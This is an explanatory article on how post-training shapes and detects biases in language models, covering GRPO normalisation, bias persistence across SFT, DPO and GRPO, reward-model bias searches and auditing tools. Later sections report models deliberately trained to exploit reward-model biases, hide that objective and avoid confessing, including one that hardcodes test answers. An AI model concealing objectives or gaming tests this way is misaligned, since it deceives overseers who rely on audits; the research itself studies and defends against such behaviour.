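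Another problem is that the starting score depends on the prompt. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 50.6% on MATH-500 with its official prompt template and at 69.0% with the bare question. Training with coin-flip rewards brought the model to 70.8%, so it may have done little more than undo the harm from the template. Wu and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the experiment. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one prompted with a few worked examples. Training with true rewards brought the model to 78.5%, well above any of these baselines.

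### Strong models and random rewards

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both clipping and contamination as the main cause. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence against clipping than it looks, because with coin-flip rewards the unclipped part averages out over many updates, while even a small correction adds up if it always has the same direction.

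Their training runs are better evidence. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Random rewards also helped a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, both with and without clipping. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training broke down soon afterwards. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, even though it may also have been trained on the test questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. But they note that both the Llama model's base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so memorisation could still explain its gains.

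Their theory doesn't explain the gain either. It measures how much advantage correct responses lose when coin flips replace true rewards. In a group of 16, the average loss is 4 if half the responses are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The loss is smaller for strong models, and their training fluctuates less. But in both cases the loss equals the entire advantage that correct responses would have had under true rewards, so on average coin-flip rewards don't push the model towards them.

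Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider the dispute open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models. Their synthesis, *Checking the Checkers*, covers 58 studies published up to September 2026. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that clipping concentrates a policy on what it already does, which does seem to be the case. Chen and colleagues found that with random rewards the policy's entropy fell when clipping was on and rose when it was off, which agrees with the token probabilities that Shao and colleagues recorded. Whether accuracy improves as a result of this concentration depends on the model and the test.

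A new training method can look effective even when any reward would have worked. In the synthesis, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family, adding a random-reward run for comparison, and using benchmarks newer than the model.

### Dividing by response length

Liu and colleagues trace two other biases in GRPO to its normalisation. One arises because GRPO averages each response's contribution over its tokens. Suppose one response in a group of four is correct, so that each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Each token of a wrong response receives −0.0029 if the response has 200 tokens, but −0.00029 if it has 2,000. The update therefore discourages each token of the longer response only a tenth as much, even though the two responses are equally wrong.

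Among correct responses, the same division reinforces the tokens of short answers more strongly. The updates therefore favour short correct answers and long wrong ones. Unlike the length bias of some reward models, this one arises even though the reward does not depend on length.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, and the model's responses grew steadily longer during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason more carefully. Liu and colleagues argue that the division by length may have contributed to the growth. They also found this division in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they examined, although the PPO formula does not contain it.

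Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, so that every token in the two wrong responses above receives the same push. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method, responses under ordinary GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on five benchmarks substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed the same pattern, which suggests that some of the added length under GRPO was not useful reasoning.

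*DAPO* solves the problem differently, dividing by the total number of tokens in the group. A long response then has more influence than a short one, but each token counts equally. The change raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41% to 42%, though the team reports that training became more stable and response length grew in a healthier way.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

The second bias affects how much each question counts. When rewards are 1 or 0, their standard deviation is largest if half the responses are correct and shrinks as the group approaches all right or all wrong. Dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger advantage. The table shows the effect for a group of 16, where the total is the sum of the advantages' absolute values.

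| Correct responses | Advantage of a correct response, before and after division | Total for the group, before and after division |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 → 1.00 | 8.0 → 16.0 |
| 1 of 16 | 0.94 → 3.87 | 1.9 → 7.7 |

The half-solved question has 4.3 times the weight of the hard one before the division and 2.1 times after it. An easy question with 15 correct responses also gains relative weight, because its single wrong response gets an advantage of −3.87.

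On easy questions, the extra weight favours what the model already does, helping to remove the last alternatives to an approach that already works. On hard questions, it instead strengthens rare successes, which may be useful new approaches or lucky guesses.

Removing the division by the standard deviation restores the original weights, but its separate effect is hard to judge because Dr. GRPO also removed GRPO's length normalisation. The clearest difference between the two methods was in response length, which the change to length normalisation explains more directly. *DAPO* keeps the division by the standard deviation but replaces groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong, since these provide no signal. That step raised its AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any part of the recipe, but nearly solved and nearly impossible questions still get extra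 weight.

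## Whether further training removes an earlier bias

After a model picks up a bias, it usually goes through several more training stages before it reaches users, and the new data at each stage could dilute the bias. Researchers who track biases across stages have found conflicting results. In some experiments a bias survives almost any later training, and in others one round of fine-tuning erases it.

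### Swapping instruction data between models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measures 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. A model shows the framing effect, for example, if it prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". For each bias, the paper compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt containing a trigger, such as an irrelevant number. The bias score is the difference between them, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

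The experiment used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different instruction datasets. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on both datasets, with three random seeds per combination. Comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of a score is noise. Comparing the four combinations separates the effect of the base model from that of the instruction data.

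Scores varied moderately between seeds, but models with the same base still resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. The average distance between two models' sets of scores was 1.18 if they shared a base and 1.33 if they did not. It was 1.24 if they shared instruction data and 1.28 if they did not. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

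The base model therefore matters more, but two models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than models with different bases. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the effect may not come entirely from pretraining text.

The pretrained models did not always show the bias themselves. On a test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning. After their developers' fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the team swapped the instruction data, most models were still biased in the direction associated with their base model. Pretraining seems to have determined how each model would respond to instruction data, even though the bias was barely visible before fine-tuning.

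### Stances that supervised fine-tuning sets

Itzhak and colleagues studied training only up to supervised fine-tuning, but Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) also covered preference training in *Value Drifts*. At checkpoints during training, they asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each response as supportive, neutral or opposed.

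SFT quickly moved the models towards the stances in its data. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral. Training on WildChat made Llama 3 3B 38 points more neutral on immigration, and most of that change came within the first 9% of training. In Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive, and training on it raised the same model's support by 15 points.

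Preference training on two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, had smaller effects. Bhatia and colleagues call them minimal, but that description fits DPO better than PPO or SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model. On three topics with UltraFeedback, DPO changed no stance by more than 13 points, but PPO changed one by 20 and SimPO changed one by 27.

The team attributes the small effects to the data, since the chosen and rejected responses usually take the same stance and differ in style. To test this, they had a language model write a supportive and an opposed response to each of 9,453 prompts, then always labelled the same side as preferred. When support was preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 53 points. When opposition was preferred, the model shifted only partway towards it, and opposition did not become its main stance. PPO hardly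 changed the model's stance in either direction, though a smaller KL penalty allowed larger shifts.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference data with a wide enough gap in values can override the stances a model learned in SFT. In the immigration example the override was only partial, which the formula for the optimal policy would predict when a stance is rare after SFT.

SFT also appears to have the most influence in a much larger system. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers applied only SFT to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These models scored much like the production versions on safety tests, although the researchers limit their conclusion to Gemini. A trait known to come from SFT can still be hard to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that deleting SFT examples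 with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

### Training on known mixtures of opinion

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled both the opinions in the data and the order of the training methods. They chose 200 survey questions on which the most common answer differs between Democrats and Republicans, and had a language model write 25 rewordings of each question in half of the set. They then built 11 training sets in which the share of Democratic answers, p, ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They did the same for groups defined by education and by religion.

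Three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters went through five training sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT then both in either order. SFT trained the model to imitate the selected group's answer. DPO used that answer as the chosen response and the other group's as the rejected one. Each time a question came up, GRPO drew the Democratic answer with probability p and rewarded rollouts that matched the drawn answer. Every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so the last stage usually started from a roughly neutral model.

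Let n_D and n_R be the numbers of questions on which the trained model gives the Democratic and the Republican answer. The two main measures are

agreement = n_D / (n_D + n_R)

amplification = agreement − p if p > 0.5, or p − agreement if p < 0.5

An agreement score of 0.5 is neutral, and positive amplification means the model is more lopsided than its data. After SFT on 60% Democratic answers, Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.72, so its amplification was 0.12. After SFT, DPO and then GRPO with 80% Democratic answers, its agreement score was only 0.74, an amplification of −0.06.

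On reworded questions, every path amplified the imbalance on average, and paths that ended in GRPO amplified it least. The scoring exaggerates the effect because it counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question would have an agreement score of 1. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank, especially after SFT, but remained. It largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. On questions that training had not covered, agreement still shifted towards the majority in the data, but usually by less than the data's imbalance.

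Reversing the order of the answer options usually reversed the effect of the mixture, so the models had partly learned which option number to give. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how training overwrites a learned response than about political values.

### Restoring neutrality

To test whether later training can remove a preference, Liu and colleagues used SFT to train 11 copies of Llama, one on each mixture. The copies' agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The team then put each copy through the five paths again, applying SFT twice in the SFT path and varying the mixture in the final stage. They later repeated the experiment with the other two models.

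A second round of SFT made every copy neutral when 40% to 60% of the answers in its training data were Democratic. DPO on balanced pairs left the copies' bias nearly unchanged. The copy trained only on Republican answers became neutral when 70% of the DPO pairs favoured the Democratic answer. GRPO never made that copy neutral, even when it rewarded only Democratic answers.

| Training path | Average amplification | Starting models, out of 11, that no final mixture made neutral |
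|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | None |
| SFT, DPO | 0.17 | At most 2 for each base model |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.09 | At most 2 for each base model |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.13 | Llama 3, Qwen 7, OLMo 0 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.04 | Llama 4, Qwen 5, OLMo 8 |

The training objectives explain much of this. The SFT loss is lowest when the model matches the proportions in its data, regardless of its starting point. DPO instead measures change from a reference model, here a copy of the biased starting model. If the labels split evenly, the best-fitting reward gap is zero and the optimal policy is the reference model. If 70% of labels favour the opposing answer, the gap is 0.85. At the team's β of 0.1, this multiplies the odds of that answer by about 4,800, enough to cancel a very strong preference.

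The likelier obstacle to removing the bias is a shortage of samples of the answer GRPO would need to reinforce. If a copy of the model almost never gives the Democratic answer, GRPO has little or nothing to reinforce. The same kind of shortage can delay learning on rare classes. Running DPO before GRPO can make it worse, because DPO tends to make a policy more confident. A pull towards the reference model cannot be the obstacle, because GRPO had no KL penalty in these runs.

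This also changes how to interpret GRPO's low amplification. GRPO started from neutral models in the earlier experiment and barely changed the policy, so the models stayed neutral. If the starting model is biased, such small changes leave the bias in place.

SFT's learning rate was also 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, so larger update steps may partly explain why it could reset a preference.

### How easily a reversed preference returns

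Two models with the same agreement score can differ in how easily further training reverses their preference. Liu and colleagues took copies of Llama that had been trained on only Republican answers and then shifted to Democratic ones by either DPO or a second round of SFT. They fine-tuned these copies on just 40 Republican answers to other questions. This flipped back 21% of the Democratic answers in the copies shifted by SFT and 63% in those shifted by DPO.

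The team also halved the change in weights from the final stage, which flipped 38% of the Democratic answers after SFT and 94% after DPO. The difference in learning rates could again partly explain the gap, but the DPO models evidently retained more of their original preference than their answers showed. A developer who tests only the answers could conclude too early that the bias is gone.

### Transfer to student models

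Developers often use distillation, training a small student model to reproduce a larger teacher's answers. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama teachers with opposite preferences answer questions that did not ask for opinions. The questions, 5,000 from each of three datasets, covered common sense, general knowledge and grade-school maths.

The students still picked up a little of their teachers' preferences. On the reworded questions, the paired teachers' agreement scores differed by 62.8 points on average. The gap between their students was 1.5 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 3.6 for Llama 3.2 3B and 5.6 for OLMo 2 1B, or 2% to 9% of the teachers' gap. The average effect was positive for every training path, dataset, pair of groups and student model.

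The teachers' tendency to pick certain option numbers may account for some of the gap. On the common-sense questions, which had numbered options, paired teachers differed by as much as 65 points in how often they answered "1". But the gap also appeared after distillation on maths problems, where the teachers wrote free-form solutions.

### Biases that the labels barely address

Most preference data was not designed to remove a particular bias, but *Aligning to What?* (2025), by Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, targeted covert bias against speakers of African American Language (AAL). The team gave a model the same tweet in AAL and in mainstream English, followed by words such as "He is", and compared the probabilities the model assigned to traits such as "brilliant". These prompts never mentioned race, whereas a separate test of overt bias named the racial group.

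Llama 3 8B associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American Language (AAL), and neutral ones with mainstream English. Training on HH-RLHF with DPO and two other preference methods left this pattern largely intact, while overt associations changed more. Longer training and other preference datasets made little difference. Translating the preference data into AAL shifted some associations but not the overall pattern.

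Barnhart and colleagues also found that SFT made the associations harder to change. The average shift in the association between traits and AAL was 0.175 on a logarithmic scale with DPO alone, and 0.053 when SFT on 100,000 examples came first. This agrees with other evidence that SFT limits what later stages do, but it comes from one model and one SFT dataset. The average shift also does not show whether the bias became smaller. The team trained only small corrections to the weights, so full fine-tuning might have more effect.

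Stereotype scores were similarly stable in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026). The test measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical of two versions of a sentence about different groups. A score of 50% is neutral. OLMo 2 1B scored 59.1% after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and 59.4% after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

The base model's influence also persisted in a study of tact. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, asked models what someone would say about, for example, a friend's cake that deserved one star. They used the choices to estimate how much weight a model gave to being informative, to being kind, and to being seen as striking a particular balance between the two. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1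 8B in eight combinations of model, preference dataset (one of two) and training method (DPO or PPO).

The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Training on HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness, led the models to give more weight to kindness than training on UltraFeedback did. But Qwen continued to value information more than Llama did, whichever dataset or method the team used. The one exception was the balance that the models tried to project, which PPO brought to about the same value in all four combinations of model and dataset. Under DPO, Qwen and Llama still clearly differed on this measure. Each run passed through the preference data only once, so longer training might have narrowed the other differences.

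### Why the studies disagree

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a study of geopolitical bias, seems to contradict *Planted in Pretraining* outright. It found that six of seven pretrained models were close to neutral between countries and became biased only in later training. Qwen's preference for China rose from −0.15 to 2.91 in log-odds, or from about 46% to 95% in probability. The seventh model, GLM 4, became less biased, perhaps because its "base" version had already been trained on instruction data.

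The geopolitical study compares each model before and after fine-tuning, which shows when a bias becomes visible, while Itzhak and colleagues compare fine-tuned models with one another, which shows what makes their biases differ. Both results can hold for the same bias. Belief bias, for example, was near zero in both pretrained models and emerged in opposite directions after fine-tuning.

The content of the training data explains more of the disagreement than the training stage does. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias towards harmless options in two related models. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias stayed flat through SFT and jumped at DPO. OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same stages without a jump. The Instruct model's preference pairs compare chat responses, while the Think model's compare the quality of reasoning. The bias therefore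 jumped at DPO only where the labels concerned the assistant's conduct. Where labels relate to a bias only indirectly, a large amount of data may compensate, as when roughly 100,000 general preference pairs narrowed the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models.

Some of the apparent persistence may also reflect how the models were tested. The dialect and stereotype studies measure the probabilities of words or sentences outside a normal conversation, whereas preference training mainly changes what a model writes as an assistant. A model could give users fairer answers while those probabilities barely change, or it could keep associations that no longer show in its answers.

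## How biases are detected

Most of the biases described so far were found because someone already suspected them. OpenAI, for example, compared rollouts with and without creature words only after people had noticed the goblins. Testing a suspected bias requires a fair comparison. Finding an unsuspected one also requires candidates to test, which researchers increasingly use language models to propose. The methods also differ in whether they examine the preference data, the reward model or the policy.

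### Describing what raters reward

Researchers can easily count bold text in winning and losing responses, but they must first think to look for it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the features from the data. The method converts the two responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such lists into recognisable components, then reduces the difference to 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair.

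A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the team discards descriptions that don't track the feature. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects the labels when length is held constant:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( a + w · z + c · d )

Here z is how much more strongly response A shows the feature than response B, and d is the difference in word count. The regression fits a, w and c to the labels.

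The steps before the regression use no labels, so a developer can check what a dataset can measure before paying annotators. In PRISM, which has responses from 21 models, answers to contentious questions differ mainly in style and in whether they engage with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote deliberately varied answers, which differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. If paired responses never differ on a value, the reward model is likely to keep its base model's leaning on that value.

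The regression then shows what the raters favoured. In votes from Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and raters often preferred a harmful answer to the refusal. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who combines the two datasets therefore trains on conflicting labels.

These effects are correlations, and some are misleading. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

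The features account for about 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting labels, so reward models also learn things the descriptions don't cover. The analysis excludes questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The analysis would probably also have missed the source of OLMo 3's sycophancy, because that model's preference pairs contained almost no visible examples of it.

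### Matched pairs

Matched pairs, which differ in only one feature, can test a reward model for a suspected bias. Researchers usually report the win rate, which is how often the version with the feature scores higher, or the mean gap between the scores. These can point in opposite directions, as in this invented test of bold text on five prompts:

| Prompt | Score with bold | Score without bold | Gap |
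|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 |

The win rate is 4/5, or 80%, but the mean gap is −1.0/5, or −0.2. A policy that could treat each prompt separately would use more bold text on four of the five, so here the win rate is the better guide. But the win rate doesn't measure the size of the gaps. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of bold text by 2.7 and a gap of 0.4 multiplies them by 55.

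The test also needs an outside standard to tell a bias from a justified preference. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a judge. They count a feature as a bias if its mean gap is positive and the judge prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. This rule misses any bias that the judge shares. GPT-4 Turbo strongly favors bold text, for example, so it would have been a poor judge of that feature. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers, so they could measure a bias by the errors it causes.

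Making the pairs is difficult because a rewrite that adds a list may also change the length or tone. Wang and colleagues asked for minimal edits and used rewriting models from three companies, reasoning that a bias in the reward model should appear with all three. They tested the Skywork reward model based on Llama 8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Adding a list changed its score by 0.02 points on average across a broad mix of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. A test on general prompts would have missed this preference. The preference may be partly justified, since instructions often read better as a list.

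A matched-pair test alone also cannot predict what a policy will learn. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the word "AI" became more common even with a reward model that penalised it in matched pairs. To predict that outcome, a developer needs to measure the reward tilt on the policy's own samples. The matched pairs then help explain where the tilt comes from.

### Searching for unknown biases

Christian and colleagues' exhaustive token search doesn't require researchers to suspect a particular bias beforehand, but it covers only very short answers. To search longer responses, Wang and colleagues had a language model propose the features to test. For each of 20 topics, they sampled responses from several models, scored them, and asked a language model which features were more common in the high-scoring ones. Over several rounds, they tested the suggested features with matched pairs, kept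 the most promising, and asked for variations on them.

The search produced 17 candidate biases in seven of the topics, and ten held up on new prompts. When users wanted support for a conspiracy theory, the reward model scored responses higher if they told users that their vigilance showed responsible scepticism. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, it scored responses higher if they described the mistakes that get people caught.

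The oddest result was the reward model's preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. It emerged because one sampled response contained a typo. The language model first proposed spelling errors, which the reward model penalised, and then repeated words, which it penalised more. It next proposed extra spaces, which raised the score by 0.91 points. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41 points, although the judge preferred them only 3% of the time.

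Another candidate was unsourced quotations from officials in answers about made-up events. This led the team to test a broader feature, specific false details about such events. Adding these details raised the score by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of pairs. This bias is probably more dangerous than the spacing one, because language models often invent details but almost never write triple spaces.

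The team tested what the search might miss by adding artificial bonuses for headings, lists and openings like "Sure" to a reward model's scores. The language model proposed the right feature most reliably when many responses had it and many did not. Later rounds can find rarer features, as they did with the spaces, but only by chance. *BiasScope* (2026) applies a similar cycle of proposals and tests to language models that act as judges, and lists only new biases that change the judge's behaviour.

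### RewardExplainer

Wang and colleagues' search starts from scratch for each reward model and topic. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate language model, the explainer, to propose good candidates straight away. The explainer is given two responses, along with which one the reward model scored higher, and writes short hypotheses about why that response scored higher.

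Another language model tests each hypothesis by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In one example, the prompt was a question about why cattle can fly, and the hypothesis was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Removing the direct opening from a better answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75, so the hypothesis passed both tests. The researchers then trained the explainer with DPO, using hypotheses that passed both tests as the chosen responses and others as the rejected ones.

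Researchers tested explainers built on three language models against three reward models, using 300 new response pairs. Between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of features. More than half of the explanations failed at least one test, even though most sounded plausible, so a language model's explanation of a reward model needs testing before anyone relies on it.

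Passing both tests shows that a behaviour affects the score, but not that rewarding it is a mistake. Saying plainly that cattle cannot fly is a good answer. To find likely biases, He and colleagues generated hypotheses for 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, and filtered for those that seemed unrelated to quality. This left six candidates:

- padding an answer with repetition
- using more polished wording
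- restating the user's own details
- adding related topics that nobody asked about
- sounding more decisive than the evidence allows
- adding precise-looking statements of uncertainty

The last of these shows how much depends on judgement. A stated confidence level helps the reader if the number reflects how likely the model is to be right, but misleads if the model made it up.

### Comparing a policy before and after fine-tuning

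A policy has no score to inspect, but developers can compare it with the model it started from. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this without asking either model any questions. They run both models on ordinary web text and record each possible next token's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. For token v after text x, the change is

Δ_v(x) = ℓ_after,v(x) − ℓ_before,v(x)

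At each position, researchers list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then rank tokens by how often each appears on these lists, typically over the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts.

For any preceding text, Δ ranks possible next tokens in the same order as the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, so Diff Mining in effect measures the implicit reward one token at a time. Christian and colleagues weighted each token by its probability to keep out junk tokens. Diff Mining relies on repetition instead, since a random change is unlikely to recur across thousands of positions.

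The method works on unrelated text because fine-tuning tends to change a model's predictions there too. A model trained on false claims about baking gives slightly higher scores to baking words everywhere, even where it would never produce them. When Kocher and colleagues compared a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's reasoning with the original, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Alright". A variant groups tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts, and it separated baking terms from coding terms in a model trained on both.

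Diff Mining requires the logits of both models, which must share a tokenizer. It outputs single tokens, so it is better suited to detecting verbal habits than tendencies with no fixed vocabulary, such as agreeing with the user. It also detects only differences between the models, so it can reveal a bias that fine-tuning amplified but not one that the policy inherited unchanged.

### The model with 52 planted biases

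Nobody has a complete list of a real model's biases, so it is hard to tell how many a method has missed. Researchers therefore plant known biases in a model and see which ones a method can find. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents describing 52 made-up preferences of reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective.

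Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model on the documents, then used DPO to favour responses that exploited more of the biases. The model also began to exploit biases held out of the DPO data. Another round of DPO taught it to conceal the objective.

Automated questioning often got the model to reveal its objective before this last round, but almost never afterwards. Having the model write the user's next message also failed, as did having it complete a third-person description of its own behaviour. In the original experiment, these two indirect methods had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

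The model's internal activity was more informative. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama contained a feature that became active when the model added an unnecessary decimal place, recommended a film or put a country's population in brackets. The same feature responded to the training documents, but it also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers already knew which behaviours to look for, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know this.

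Diff Mining, applied to this public version, found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases in a single pass. "Kotlin" ranked fifth, matching a bias about that programming language, and "chocolate" ranked eighth. The tokens it found depended on the text used. Multilingual text brought out words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and maths problems brought out "odds", which matched one about probabilities.

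The matches that make up the "third" are leads rather than discoveries. An investigator who sees "chocolate" would know where to look, but not that the model adds it to recipes where it doesn't belong. Some matches are also loose, such as "math" for a habit of reassuring users that maths is difficult, and matches are easier to see for someone who already has the list of biases.

### AuditBench

A single model with a planted behaviour may happen to suit one detection tool. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained half the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by using KTO, a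 preference method that also penalises confessions.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows results over 16 runs per model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
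| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was decisive because the agent used the tools badly on its own. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted it. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those faults.

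Tools that read the model's internal activity helped in some cases. The agent identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, but it did so in 15 using text continuation with the helper. The agent also overlooked good evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the test answers, the autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

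Success depended as much on how the researchers had trained a model as on the tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then on evasive answers, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A tool tested only on models trained on documents would therefore look much better than it is.

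*AuditBench* did not test any method that compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, so its results cannot be compared with Diff Mining's. It also planted each behaviour through narrow training on a single trait. A bias that rewards have gradually strengthened may be spread more thinly through a model and be harder to find, although the model would not have been trained to conceal it.

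## How reward biases are corrected, and why one correction can create another bias

A developer who finds a bias in a reward model can retrain the model, adjust the scores it outputs or edit its internal activity. Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and instead redesign the KL penalty to match people's preferences, change GRPO's normalisation or filter mentions of goblins out of the SFT data. The advantage of correcting the reward is that one fix applies to every policy trained against it. But the features of a response are correlated, so a change meant to affect only length can also affect how confident or accurate a policy's answers are.

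### Retraining on altered pairs

He and colleagues used the likely biases that their explainer found, such as padding and overly decisive wording, to build new training data. They took ordinary preference pairs, left the chosen response unchanged, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to include one of the biases. They dropped any pair in which the rewrite had failed or the chosen response was no longer clearly better. They then fine-tuned the reward model with the usual loss, where ỹ_r is the rewritten response:

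L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, ỹ_r) )

Suppose the chosen response scores one point above the original rejected one, and the reward model gives a one-point bonus for padding. Padding the rejected response makes the two scores equal, which raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69. Training can lower the loss again by shrinking the bonus.

More preference data of any kind might help, so the researchers also fine-tuned each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary data. The table shows scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks fool a reward model.

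| Reward model | Original | Ordinary pairs | Altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data alone produced more than half of each gain. The altered pairs mattered more on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where they added 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B beyond the gain from ordinary data. Scores for general ability changed by less than two points. The Skywork model's score for resisting sycophancy fell from 79.5 to 77.1, although its overall score rose.

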